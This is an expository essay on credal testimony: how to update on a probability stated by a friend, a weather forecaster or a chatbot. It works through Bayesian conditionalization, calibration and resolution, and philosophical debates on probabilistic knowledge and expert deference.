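# Credal Testimony: How to Update on a Stated Probability from a Person or an AI

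## Stated probabilities, credences and calibration: what the reader needs

Credal testimony is testimony that reports a degree of belief. Someone who tells a friend "I am 80% confident that the shop is open" gives credal testimony, whereas "the shop is open" is a flat claim. The friend who hears the percentage has to decide how to use it. Weather forecasters and doctors have long given this kind of testimony, and AI systems now do so whenever they attach a percentage to an answer.

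Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the ferry to an island runs on Sundays in winter. The chatbot says it does and marks the answer "80% confident". Before reading the answer, she would have put the chance at about 40%, because she half remembers a closed ticket office one January. She can respond in three ways. She can adopt the chatbot's number and become 80% confident herself. She can treat the chatbot's answer and stated confidence as evidence and combine that evidence with what she already thought. Or she can correct the number using the chatbot's record. If she knows that only 65% of the answers it marked "80% confident" were true, she can use 65% instead.

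She can adopt the number without knowing anything about the chatbot's past, but to correct it she needs a tally of its earlier answers. To treat it as evidence, she needs an opinion about how likely the chatbot would be to give such an answer if the ferry ran, and how likely if it did not.

### Credence, odds and conditionalization

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, measured from 0 to 1, so a person who is 80% confident of something has a credence of 0.8 in it. Most Bayesians, the philosophers and statisticians who study rules for degrees of belief, accept two core rules. One is that credences should behave like probabilities, which means that none is negative and that, when exactly one of a set of possibilities must be true, the credences in them add up to 1. The user who gives the ferry 0.4 should therefore give 0.6 to its not running. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's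 *Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates a traditional argument for this rule with a person who has credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial. If she bets in line with her credences, she will pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false. She will then have spent $105 to get back $100, whether or not the claim is true.

Under the other rule, conditionalization, a person who learns something should set her new credence in a proposition equal to her old credence in it conditional on what she has learned. To do this, she gives zero credence to every possibility that the new information rules out, then multiplies her credences in the remaining possibilities by a common factor so that they add up to 1.

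Suppose the user thinks that the chatbot would give this very answer ("yes", at 80%) with probability 0.3 if the ferry runs and 0.1 if it does not. In the remaining cases it would say no, or state some other figure. Before she reads the answer she then has four possibilities in view:

| | Chatbot gives this answer | Chatbot gives some other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ferry runs (0.4) | 0.12 | 0.28 |
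| Ferry does not run (0.6) | 0.06 | 0.54 |

Once she reads the answer, she can rule out the right-hand column. The remaining entries are 0.12 and 0.06. Dividing each by their sum, 0.18, gives two thirds and one third, so her credence in the ferry rises from 0.4 to about 0.67.

The same sum is quicker in odds, the ratio of the probability for a claim to the probability against it. Her credence of 0.4 amounts to odds of 2 to 3. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false, here 0.3 divided by 0.1, or 3. The rule is then

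posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

and 2 to 3, multiplied by 3, gives 2 to 1, or two thirds again. The figure of 80% does not appear anywhere in this arithmetic. It matters only through the likelihood ratio, that is, through what she thinks about when the chatbot produces that figure. If she thought it equally probable either way, the ratio would be 1 and she would stay at 0.4. A user who started at 0.6 and accepted the ratio of 3 would finish at about 0.82, slightly above the chatbot's own number.

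Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, describe this treatment for reported credences in general, in which the listener learns "his credence is q" and conditionalizes on it. They regard the result as correct for anyone who already has the necessary likelihoods, but doubt that real people usually have them. In their example, you have just met a professor from a distant university. You may be ready to take her opinion seriously, but you cannot have had earlier views about which credences she would report under which conditions. The same doubt applies to the 0.3 and 0.1 in the ferry case.

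### Calibration and resolution

A record of past forecasts is one place to look for firmer numbers. It can show two separate merits. One is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) uses rain as an example. If a forecaster gives a probability of about p on many occasions, rain should follow on a fraction p of them, allowing for chance fluctuation. Meteorologists call this property "reliability", but philosophers of testimony use that word for something else. AI developers have also adopted the ideal. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* lists being "calibrated" among the honesty standards that Anthropic sets for its Claude models.

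The other merit is resolution, which is how far a source's stated probabilities separate the cases that turn out true from those that turn out false. The table shows the probability of rain that three invented forecasters stated on ten days, and whether it rained.

| Day | Ann | Ben | Cal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | rain |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | dry |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | rain |
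| 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | rain |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | dry |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | dry |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | rain |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | rain |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | dry |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | dry |

Ann, Ben and Cal each gave a probability of rain for the same ten days, and it rained on five of them. Ann said 0.5 every day, so she was perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts didn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Ben was also perfectly calibrated, and he distinguished the wet days from the dry ones fairly well. It rained on four of the five days when he said 0.8 and on one of the five when he said 0.2. Cal sorted the days exactly as Ben did but was overconfident, because it rained on only four of the five days when he said 0.9.

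Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives formulas that put figures on these differences. Let N be the number of forecasts, nₖ the number of times a forecaster stated the value Pₖ, oₖ the number of those times that the event occurred, and ō its overall frequency. Then

calibration error = Σ (nₖ/N) × (oₖ/nₖ − Pₖ)²

resolution = Σ (nₖ/N) × (oₖ/nₖ − ō)²

Ann and Ben have a calibration error of 0, and Cal has one of 0.01. Ann's resolution is 0, and Ben's and Cal's are both 0.09. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes (1 for rain, 0 for dry), so lower is better. It equals the calibration error minus the resolution plus ō(1 − ō), which depends only on the weather and is 0.25 here. Ann scores 0.25, Ben 0.16 and Cal 0.17. Cal is overconfident but still scores much better than Ann, who is calibrated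 but whose forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

A listener can also correct Cal's forecasts without his help. Recalibration, in the simple form that Siegert describes, replaces each stated probability with how often the event has happened when the forecaster gave that probability. Cal's 0.9 becomes 0.8 and his 0.1 becomes 0.2, which makes his forecasts the same as Ben's. Recalibration doesn't improve Ann's forecasts, because her 0.5 stays at 0.5. Zhu and Ebert make the general point that statistical correction can always enforce calibration but cannot improve resolution.

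In practice, the method needs far more than ten days of data. Siegert warns of trouble when a forecaster uses nearly as many different values as there are forecasts. In the extreme case, each value occurs once, so its "frequency" can only be 0 or 1. Philosophers disagree about how much a good record entitles a listener to conclude about the next forecast.

### Testimony and the right to trust it

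Philosophers have mostly studied flat testimony, in which a speaker says that p and a hearer comes to believe that p. Their longest-running dispute is about what the hearer needs, beyond the speaker's word, to be justified in believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* introduces the dispute with two cases. In the first, a friend you know to be a highly reliable sports reporter tells you that your team won last night, and your belief is clearly justified. In the second, a stranger tells you the same thing, and it is much less clear whether you may believe him, because you have no reason either to doubt him or to think him truthful.

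Reductionists hold that the hearer needs positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and that these reasons must not ultimately rest on other testimony. Justification from testimony then reduces to justification from perception, memory and inference. The view goes back to David Hume, who traced our trust in witnesses to our experience that facts usually match their reports. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* sets out the hearer's inference: the speaker is telling me that p; she, or people like her, have generally been reliable about such things; so she is probably reliable now; so p.

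Critics reply that few hearers could meet this demand. If I rely on Bill to confirm what Alice told me, and on Carly to vouch for Bill, I end up either reasoning in a circle or needing endless further witnesses. Some reductionists avoid this difficulty by asking only for reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion, but they still have trouble explaining other cases. A traveller who asks a passer-by the way to her hotel seems justified in believing the answer, though she knows almost nothing about him. So does a three-year-old who believes her parents, though she has had little time to check how reliable they are.

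Non-reductionists hold instead that a hearer has a presumptive right to believe what she hears, and loses it only when she has good reason to think the testimony false or unreliable. Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, argued that such trust is natural, since it is strongest in childhood, before experience could have supported it, and experience later limits it. The standard objection is that non-reductionism permits gullibility. It would let a reader justifiably believe an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website simply because she has no reason to doubt him. Hybrid views combine elements of both positions. One requires positive reasons from adults but not from young children. Another accepts fairly weak reasons from the hearer, provided that the speaker is in fact reliable.

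A reductionist would want the ferry user to have some independent ground for trusting the chatbot, such as experience of its earlier answers. A non-reductionist might let her accept the answer by default, but it is unclear what she would be accepting. *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006), an earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry under the same title, gives a default rule that it is correct for a hearer to accept what a speaker asserts under normal conditions, unless she has special reason to object. "Accept" there means full, unqualified belief. The entry cites the argument that qualified beliefs are hard to store in memory and keep up to date. It also distinguishes "guarded" statements such as "I am pretty sure that p" from standard assertions. Applied directly to the chatbot's answer, the rule would have the user believe outright that the ferry runs, which is more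 than the chatbot told her.

Van Elswyk argues in *Hedged testimony* that philosophers have overlooked hedged statements, such as "the dog lay down, I think". Many define testimony as assertion and count hedged statements as conjectures, which excludes them from the subject. Yet hedging is common, and in some settings where linguists have measured it, a hedge occurs every fifteen seconds. In *Excessive Testimony*, Dellsén counts a remark beginning "it's 90% likely that" as testimony under suitable conditions, but finds very little written on how a hearer should adjust her confidence to the conviction a speaker expresses.

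Mathematical work on witnesses has used probabilities since the time of Leibniz. In a typical problem, some witnesses say a thing happened, others deny it, each has a certain probability of being right, and a juror must work out how confident to be. But as Easwaran and colleagues point out, the witnesses in these problems report full beliefs rather than probabilities. Each probability in the problem measures a witness's reliability.

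### What a source states, what it believes, and how often it is right

A person's degree of belief is not in general the same as her reliability, and the number she states can differ from both. A builder may privately give himself a 60% chance of finishing by Friday but tell the client 80% to keep her calm. His past promises of this kind have come true 40% of the time. Dellsén distinguishes the conviction a speaker's words express from the confidence she actually has. Easwaran and colleagues do allow that treating a witness who is right 80% of the time as if she had said "80%" gives reasonable results in many cases.

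"Reliability" is ambiguous. It may mean the probability that a claim is true given that the source reports it, or the probability that the source reports it given that it is true. *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives a medical example in which the two differ widely. One patient in five is sick, and a test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. The odds of sickness start at 1 to 4, the likelihood ratio is 3, and a positive result brings the odds to 3 to 4. About 43% of patients who test positive are therefore sick, compared with the 90% of sick patients who test positive.

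The ferry user sees only the stated number. She could use a tally of the chatbot's earlier answers to work out how often it has been right when it said it was "80% confident", even if nobody knew whether it has anything that counts as a credence.

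## A friend who says "60 per cent": can a degree of belief be passed on like knowledge?

A friend who has just walked past the shop tells you that it is open. She knows that it is, and now you know too. Many philosophers describe testimony this way. Elizabeth Fricker calls telling a means of "letting someone else know what one already knows oneself". Jäger and Shackel (2025), in *Testimonial Authority and Knowledge Transmission*, find two principles in this picture. The first is that if a speaker knows something and tells it to a hearer who has no good reason to doubt it, that is sufficient to put the hearer in a position to know it too. The second is that a hearer can get knowledge from testimony only if the speaker, or someone earlier in the chain, already had it.

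Now suppose the friend has not been past the shop. It is a public holiday, and she says there is a 60% chance that the shop is open, based on what she remembers the owner doing on earlier holidays. If testimony works as before, you should adopt her credence of 0.6. But she doesn't know that the shop is open, so it is unclear what knowledge she has to pass on. You may also have had your own opinion before she spoke, and it is unclear why you should discard it.

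### Knowing that something is 60% likely

Epistemologists have traditionally reserved the word "knowledge" for full beliefs, but Moss (2018) argues in *Probabilistic Knowledge* that credences can be knowledge too. For example, your 0.4 credence that it is raining outside can be knowledge. On her account, believing that the shop is 60% likely to be open is simply having a credence of 0.6 that it is open, so a friend who says this needs no further belief about objective chances or about her own mind. She can assert what she believes, and her hearer can come to believe the same thing.

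Greco, in *Review of Probabilistic Knowledge, by Sarah Moss*, explains why this is attractive. When I tell you that it will rain on Saturday and you believe me, what I believe, what I say and what you come to believe seem to be the same thing. Moss extends this to "it will probably rain". On this view, a hearer who accepts the friend's estimate about the shop ends up at 0.6 too, whatever her credence was before. If the friend knew that the shop was 60% likely to be open, the hearer can now know it as well.

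Bayesians usually speak only of justified credences here, but Moss has reasons for speaking of knowledge too. *Probabilistic Knowledge* (Easwaran 2018), a review of Moss's book of the same name, gives an example about action. If you know that a restaurant is probably to the left, it is irrational to walk to the right, even though you don't know for sure that the restaurant is to the left. *On Probabilistic Knowledge* (MacFarlane 2019) retells a legal example. The organisers of a rodeo know that 60% of the crowd climbed the fence to avoid paying. This justifies a credence of 0.6 that Elwood, a member of the crowd, climbed it, and a civil claim only has to be more likely than not. Yet it seems wrong that they could sue him on this basis. Moss explains that they don't know that Elwood is 60% likely to have climbed the fence, because they can't rule out that he is an exception. A steward who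 told the court "60%" would therefore pass on a justified credence but not knowledge.

The main difficulty is that knowledge has to be true. The shop is either open or closed, so in what sense could it be true that it is 60% likely to be open? Easwaran calls this the biggest worry about probabilistic knowledge. Moss's answer, roughly, is that saying "it is true that the shop is probably open" adds nothing to saying that the shop is probably open. MacFarlane thinks that a problem remains when we look back on an estimate. If you flip a fair coin and don't look at it, you seem to know that it is 50% likely to have landed heads. Once you look, you know how it landed, so you also know that it is not 50% likely to have landed heads. These two beliefs contradict each other, so they can't both be knowledge. In the same way, once you walk to the shop and see whether it is open, you have to conclude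 that your friend never knew that it was 60% likely to be open, however careful she was. This holds even if the shop is open, because you are then certain that it is.

*On What Probabilistic Knowledge Could Not Be*, an unfinished and hostile critique of the book, turns this into a general argument. If the shop is closed, nobody knows that it is at least 60% likely to be open. If it is open, nobody knows that it is at most 60% likely to be open. It must be one or the other, so nobody ever knows that it is exactly 60% likely. Moss blocks arguments of this kind by letting the meaning of such sentences depend on which possibilities the speakers have in view. But this makes probabilistic knowledge easy to lose. The critique quotes her as granting that people talking with an expert who knows the answer will often not count as knowing a probability. Your friend could then know that the shop is 60%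 likely to be open while she is talking to you, but no longer count as knowing it once the shopkeeper joins in. Greco has a related doubt. If so much depends on context, then in some contexts we can truly say that merely statistical evidence gives us probabilistic knowledge of a person's guilt. Moss appeals to a moral duty to keep in mind that an individual may be an exception to the statistics, but Greco finds this less explanatory than one might hope.

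Her critics offer two solutions. MacFarlane would make truth relative to information, so that the friend's 60% is true relative to what she knew and false relative to what you know when you reach the door. *Probabilistic Truth Relativism and Objective Chance* also relativizes truth, but builds its account around objective chances. It argues that without some such addition, knowledge of probabilities would be rare and unstable at best. *On What Probabilistic Knowledge Could Not Be* instead treats the friend's statement as a forecast, which can be more or less accurate but not true or false. Suppose Smith gives rain a 25% chance, Brown gives it 10%, and it stays dry. Brown's forecast was more accurate, but it is pointless to ask which of them knew.

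Either proposal makes it harder for a hearer simply to adopt a friend's credence. If the 60% is true only relative to the friend's information, the hearer needs to know how that information differs from her own. If it is a forecast, she needs to know how accurate the friend's forecasts are.

### The hearer's own starting point

Jäger and Shackel's objection to transmission applies even to ordinary knowledge. They assume that nobody knows a claim unless her credence in it reaches some threshold. They don't specify the threshold, and assume only that speaker and hearer sometimes share one. Together, the two transmission principles then imply what they call the Parity Requirement: after the testimony, the hearer's credence reaches the threshold if and only if the speaker's does.

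They then ask what happens if the hearer conditionalizes on the testimony. Her new credence depends on her prior odds as well as on the report's likelihood ratio. Suppose the likelihood ratio is 10. A doubtful hearer with a credence of 0.2 has prior odds of 1 to 4, and the report raises them to 10 to 4, a credence of about 0.71. A hopeful hearer with a credence of 0.8 goes from 4 to 1 to 40 to 1, a credence of about 0.98. If knowledge required a credence of 0.9, the same report could put the hopeful hearer in a position to know, but not the doubtful one.

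To apply this to stated credences, Jäger and Shackel need a likelihood ratio for "I am 60% confident". They propose that a hearer who treats a speaker as an authority takes the speaker's chance of being right to equal the speaker's credence, q, whether the claim is true or false. The likelihood ratio is then q/(1 − q), which is 1.5 for the friend's 60%. The hearer in effect multiplies her odds by the friend's, a rule called Upco.

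| Hearer's credence beforehand | After the friend's "60%" (ratio 1.5) | After a report with ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.98 |

Only the hearer who started at 0.5 ends up with the friend's credence. The hearer who started at 0.8 becomes more confident, even though the friend's credence is lower than hers was.

Both transmission principles fail in this model. Suppose the threshold for knowledge is 0.8 and a hearer starts with a credence of one sixth. A speaker with a credence of 0.9 may well know the claim, but her testimony raises the hearer's credence only to 0.64. The speaker would need a credence of about 0.95 to bring the hearer up to the threshold. So the speaker's knowledge is not sufficient for the hearer to know. Now suppose the hearer starts at 8/11, or about 0.73, and the speaker has a credence of 0.6. Both are below the threshold,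 yet the testimony raises the hearer's credence to exactly 0.8. If the hearer meets the other conditions for knowledge, she can come to know something from a speaker who doesn't know it. Jäger and Shackel conclude that a knowledgeable speaker puts a hearer in a position to know only if the hearer's prior views of the claim and of the speaker allow her credence to rise far enough.

A defender of transmission could reply that a very doubtful hearer has a reason for doubt, and that the sufficiency principle already makes an exception for her. Jäger and Shackel answer with the claim that glass is mostly empty space. They say most people have no evidence that defeats this claim but find it improbable because glass seems solid. The example isn't decisive, since the solid feel of glass looks like a reason for doubt, if a poor one. But a defender who counts every low prior as a reason for doubt has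 conceded Jäger and Shackel's main point, that transmission depends on what the hearer already thinks.

The formula for the likelihood ratio is more questionable because it treats your friend's estimate as new evidence. Suppose you both remember that the shop opened on three of the last five holidays, and each of you has a credence of 0.6 for that reason alone. Multiplying the odds would raise your credence to 0.69, even though you have learned nothing new about the shop.

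The failure of parity doesn't depend on that formula. Any fixed likelihood ratio above zero takes hearers with different priors to different credences. To bring everyone to 0.6, the ratio would have to differ from hearer to hearer. It would be 6 for someone who started at 0.2, and 0.375 for someone who started at 0.8, who would have to treat "60%" as evidence that the shop is closed. That can be reasonable. If the second hearer thinks that the friend knows everything she knows about the shop and more, she should come down to 0.6, which is the idea behind principles of deference. Conditionalization therefore allows a hearer with that opinion of her friend to copy the friend's credence. Jäger and Shackel's argument rules out copying only as a general rule.

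### What the friend's 60% is about

It therefore matters what you can infer about the friend's information from her number. On one reading, she is reporting only her state of mind, so you could accept what she says completely and still wonder whether it has any bearing on the shop. *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* (Lennertz, 2025) rejects the corresponding account of credence, on which a credence is a belief about one's own state of mind. When Amy wonders whether her package has arrived and gives it a 50% chance, she is thinking about the package, not herself. It would also be circular to explain her credence as a belief that she has that credence.

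Lennertz defends the view that a credence is a thought about evidential probability, the degree to which evidence supports a claim. Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), in *Belief about Probability*, hold that it is a belief about evidential probability. In their example, someone tosses a fair coin to decide whether the next toss will use a double-headed or a double-tailed coin. If you haven't seen the result, the evidential probability of heads on the next toss is one half, although its objective probability is already 0 or 1. They also argue from how we talk, since someone who says that rain is very likely asserts this no more firmly than someone who says that rain is unlikely. The degree of likelihood is part of what she tells you, and if you trust her you can believe that rain is very likely.

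But whose evidence is relevant? Suppose your friend bases her 60% on the owner's habits, while you saw him loading suitcases into his car last night and put the chance at 10%. If her 60% is about her evidence and your 10% is about yours, you may both be right, and you could accept everything she said and stay at 10%. Yet the two of you seem to disagree about the shop. Buchanan and Dogramaci preserve the disagreement by saying that each person should assess any such estimate by her own present evidence. Your friend's 60% is then wrong by your evidence, even if it was reasonable for her.

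That doesn't entitle you to ignore her, because your evidence now includes the fact that a sensible friend said 60%. On Buchanan and Dogramaci's account, the correct credence comes from updating on all your evidence, so their view also requires you to treat her report as evidence. How far it should move you depends on what she based it on. It should hardly move you if she didn't know about the suitcases, but it should move you a long way if she did know and said 60% because the owner's sister often runs the shop when he is away.

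A stated probability can also depend on how well the speaker has worked through her evidence. Lennertz discusses a puzzle about this from the philosopher Jason Konek. In his version, Amy knows that her package has arrived if and only if the prime number 2^82,589,933 − 1 ends in 1 or 3. She knows that it must end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, but she hasn't done the calculation, so she gives the package a 50% chance of having arrived. Her evidence already settles whether it has, so the evidential probability is 0 or 1. She knows this, so her 50% can't be a belief that the evidential probability is one half.

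Lennertz replies that Amy merely accepts the figure of 50% so that she can decide what to do, for instance whether to ask a neighbour to look on the porch. He compares her to a diner who keeps working out the tip as either $45 or $55 and settles on $50 to save time. Buchanan and Dogramaci discuss a meteorologist who knows that a drug has disrupted her ability to interpret her data, and therefore gives rain a credence of one half. They suggest that her knowledge of the drug is part of her total evidence, so one half may be correct after all.

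On either reply, Amy's 50% is a poor guide for a hearer who can do the arithmetic. The last digits of the powers of 2 repeat in the order 2, 4, 8, 6. Since 82,589,933 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, 2^82,589,933 ends in 2 and the prime, which is one less, ends in 1, so the package has arrived. A hearer who asked for Amy's reasons could work this out, but one who asked only for her percentage would stay at 50%.

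### When more conviction gives less reason

In Jäger and Shackel's model, a more confident speaker always has more influence. The likelihood ratio is 1.5 for a speaker who says 60%, 9 for one who says 90% and 99 for one who says 99%. Dellsén argues that more confidence doesn't always warrant more influence. Suppose you have no view on whether a protectionist policy would benefit the American car industry, and you ask a stranger. He might guarantee that it would and say he is "absolutely certain", or he might say he believes so and is "pretty confident". Dellsén thinks the more guarded answer gives you more reason to believe the claim.

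Dellsén argues that certainty about such a complicated question is surprising, and that bias would explain it. Someone campaigning for a candidate, for example, is more likely than an impartial person to speak so categorically. The categorical answer therefore makes it more probable that the stranger is biased, and a biased speaker is less likely to be accurate. Dellsén grants that the answer still gives you some reason to believe the claim.

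He supports this mainly by asking whether the reader agrees, but a calculation with invented numbers shows that it can happen. Suppose nine strangers in ten are honest and one in ten is a campaigner for protectionism. If the policy would help, 2% of honest strangers say they are certain it would and 40% say they are pretty confident. If it would not help, the figures are 0.5% and 20%. Whether or not it would help, half of the campaigners say they are certain and a tenth say they are pretty confident. A hearer who starts at 0.5 should move to about 0.56 on hearing "certain" and to about 0.66 on hearing "pretty confident". If there were no campaigners, she should move to 0.8 on hearing "certain" and to 0.67 on hearing "pretty confident". About one campaigner in fifty strangers is enough to make the two answers equally good evidence, because honest people are rarely certain about this question.

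The same calculation suggests that the effect should disappear for questions such as whether a shop is open. People are often certain of the answer because they have just been there, and few have any motive to mislead, so a friend who says she is certain that the shop is open should raise your confidence more than one who says 60%. Dellsén accepts this limit, and says that probably no amount of conviction is too much when the question is where the toilets are. Jäger and Shackel could also accept Dellsén's example, since they set biased speakers aside as defective authorities. But their formula then applies only to speakers whom the hearer already has grounds to think unbiased, and a very high stated probability can itself weaken those grounds.

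Dellsén thinks his example also counts against non-reductionism, the view that hearers may believe what they hear unless they have a special reason not to. If testimony justified belief directly, as perception does, it would be odd for stronger testimony to justify it less, since seeing a drawing on the wall more clearly never gives you less reason to think it is there. A non-reductionist can answer that excessive conviction is itself a special reason for doubt. Dellsén objects that hearers would then have to judge how much conviction is too much on each subject, whereas default trust was appealing because it spared them such work. The objection seems overstated, because most people become wary of a stranger who would bet his life on the effects of a tariff without needing to investigate. But a hearer who trusts by default still has to consider whether anyone could reasonably be that sure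 about the subject.

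## A weather forecaster: copying her probability, or only preferring it to your own

A friend's guess about a shop gives you little reason to drop your own opinion. A weather forecaster has satellite images, computer models and years of training, and many people who hear her say "60%" simply take over the number. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, treats his local forecaster this way. Given that her probability of rain is 60%, his is 60% too, and likewise for any other claim about the weather. Let C(A) be your credence in a claim A, and E(A) the forecaster's. The principle is then

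C(A | E(A) = n) = n

In words, your credence in A, conditional on her probability for A being n, is n.

Copying in this sense is a special case of conditionalization, so it restricts what your credence can be before she speaks. Suppose you're sure she will say either 60% or 20%, think each equally likely, and would copy either forecast. Your credence in rain must then already be 40%, the average of the two.

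Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, raises the doubt that real listeners rarely have the prior opinions that copying requires. Easwaran and colleagues raised the same doubt about likelihoods. In Roussos's example, you open a weather app and are surprised to see a 30% chance that a hurricane will strike London on Thursday. You had never thought about hurricanes in London, or about what probability the app might give them. The copying principle also covers only plain probabilities, so it doesn't tell you how to use a report such as "if the hurricane comes, there is a 70% chance of flooding".

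Roussos proposes to treat the expert's number as a direct constraint on your new credence. If the expert's probability for a hurricane is 0.3, you set your credence to 0.3 and adjust your other opinions to fit. Suppose you think your train has a 90% chance of cancellation in a hurricane and a 10% chance otherwise. Your credence in a cancellation becomes 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.34. A real person could follow this procedure. But Roussos assumes from the start that the app deserves deference, and it is harder to say when a forecaster does.

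### More information or better judgment

Elga defers to his forecaster because he thinks she has all his information about the weather and more, and because he trusts the way she forms opinions from it. Someone can have one of these merits without the other. Hall (2004), in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, distinguishes database experts, who earn deference by having more information, from analyst experts, who earn it by being better at judging what evidence supports. If you have been indoors all day, a neighbour who has just looked at the rain radar is a database expert for you, and a retired meteorologist who has been indoors with you is an analyst expert. You can copy the neighbour's probability, provided that she reads a radar screen sensibly and knows everything else you know. You should tell the meteorologist whatever you know that she doesn't before asking for her opinion.

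Elga describes a failure of each kind. If the forecaster is plainly drunk, she may have excellent data, but you shouldn't copy what she makes of it. In his other case she is sober, but you have been secretly seeding the clouds to make it rain. She doesn't know this, and her probability of rain is 5%. Copying her would be a mistake, since you have good evidence for rain that she lacks. Ignoring her would be a mistake too, because she still knows far more than you about how clouds behave. Elga's solution is to believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding. He calls an advisor whom you treat in this way a guru. If e is a complete set of probabilities that she might have, and X is your extra information, then

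C(A | her probabilities are e) = e(A | X)

This can take you far from her forecast. Suppose she gives a 1% probability that someone seeded the clouds, and a 0.6% probability that someone seeded them and it will rain. Her probability of rain given seeding is 0.6 divided by 1, or 60%, so you should be 60% confident of rain, even though the only forecast she has published is 5%.

But you can't work out the 60% from the 5%. Another forecaster who says 5% might think that seeding never works, and then her probability of rain conditional on seeding would be about 5% too. To treat someone as a guru, you need to know how she would respond to your evidence. You can't infer that from a single stated probability, so you would have to ask her.

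The idea also applies to your own later opinions. Under Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle, from which many copying principles take their name, you should treat your future self as an expert. In Elga's example, Joe remembers eating sushi this morning but expects to have forgotten it in a year. He should believe now what his future self would believe with those memories restored, so he shouldn't start doubting that he ate sushi.

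Elga thinks that hardly anyone deserves to be an expert or a guru in these strict senses, because both require you to follow the advisor whatever she says. You will believe your forecaster if she is confident that it will snow tomorrow, but if she is confident that it will rain eggplants, you will conclude that she has gone mad. Even a perfect forecaster wouldn't deserve absolute trust, since you can't be certain of your own ability to recognise one. It is also hard to limit deference to one subject. In the manuscript of *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) credits Rich Thomason with observing that evidence of any sort might bear on the weather. If you copy the forecaster about rain, you may be relying on how she weighs a rumour that your neighbour has bought a cloud-seeding plane, which her training has not prepared her to do.

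### One number or the whole forecast

A forecaster has probabilities for many things at once, but a listener usually hears only one of them. In *Local and Global Deference*, Gallow asks whether being ready to copy any one of them differs from being ready to copy them all. You defer locally if, for every claim, you would copy her probability for that claim after learning only that probability. You defer globally if you would copy all her probabilities after learning them all. Global deference implies local deference. If your probability for rain would be 0.6 after learning any complete forecast that includes "rain 60%", it must also be 0.6 after learning only that she gave rain 60%.

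The converse fails, as Haim Gaifman showed by example in 1988. In a weather version of his example, tomorrow will bring rain, snow or neither, and you give each a credence of one third. You also know that the forecaster's probabilities will be as follows.

| What will happen | Her probability of rain | Of snow | Of a dry day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Snow | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Dry | 50% | 0% | 50% |

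If you learn only that she gives rain 50%, you can rule out snow. Rain and a dry day are then equally likely, so your credence in rain is 0.5 and you have copied her. You also copy her if you learn only her probability for any other claim, including compound ones such as "rain or snow". But if you learn her whole forecast, "rain 50%, snow 50%, dry 0%", you know that you are in the top row, so you become certain of rain even though she is only 50% confident of it.

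Gallow proves that all exceptions resemble this one. The possibilities must form a ring of three or more, and you must give each of them equal credence. In each possibility, the expert must give half her probability to that possibility and half to the next one in the ring. With any other expert, you defer locally if and only if you defer globally.

Even this exception can fail if the forecaster also gives a probability for something unrelated to the weather. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and she gives heads 50%. Consider the claim that it will rain, or else snow with the coin landing heads. She gives this claim 25% only if it is going to snow. If you heard that figure, you would know that snow was coming, and your credence in the claim would be 0.5, the chance of heads, instead of her 25%. Gallow argues that an irrelevant coin can't make a forecaster less worthy of deference, so nobody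 should defer locally to her without also deferring globally. This seems right, and it means anyone who endorses copying single numbers should be prepared to defend copying whole forecasts.

### A forecaster who is unsure of her own expertise

The forecaster in Gaifman's example is odd in another way. When it is going to rain, she gives snow a 50% probability, but if it were going to snow, her forecast would have been different. If she understands this, she is unsure what her own probabilities are.

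*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) calls an expert modest if she is less than certain that her opinions are the expert's. This definition is more natural if you have decided to follow the best forecaster at the weather station, whoever that is, than if "the expert" means one particular forecaster, who presumably knows what she thinks. Suppose the best forecaster is either Maya or Lin, and Maya is 70% confident that it is herself.

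Copying now leads to a contradiction. Suppose Maya is the expert. If you copy the expert's probabilities, you should be 70% confident that Maya is the expert, since that is what Maya thinks. But you have supposed that she is, so your credence conditional on that supposition must be 100%. The argument works for any figure below 100%. You can therefore copy the expert in every case only if you are certain that the expert is certain she is the expert. Dorst and colleagues find this unacceptable, because a person who is smarter and better informed than you may well be unsure that she is.

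The problem also affects forecasts. Suppose Maya is 70% confident that her reading of the charts is better than Lin's. She thinks rain is 90% likely if hers is better and 50% likely if Lin's is, so her overall probability of rain is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 78%. If you suppose that Maya is the better forecaster, you have information she lacks, and 90% looks like a more sensible credence than 78%.

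Objective chances raise the same difficulty, and philosophers have long regarded them as the clearest example of something to copy. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, explains how it arises for theories on which the chances depend on the whole pattern of events, including future ones. There is a tiny chance that an enormous amount of tritium will come into existence and decay within minutes. If it did, the overall pattern would give tritium a half-life far below 12.26 years, and today's chances would be different. If you copy today's chances, you must give this future some small credence, conditional on the chances being what they are. But if those are the chances, this future is impossible, so your credence should be zero.

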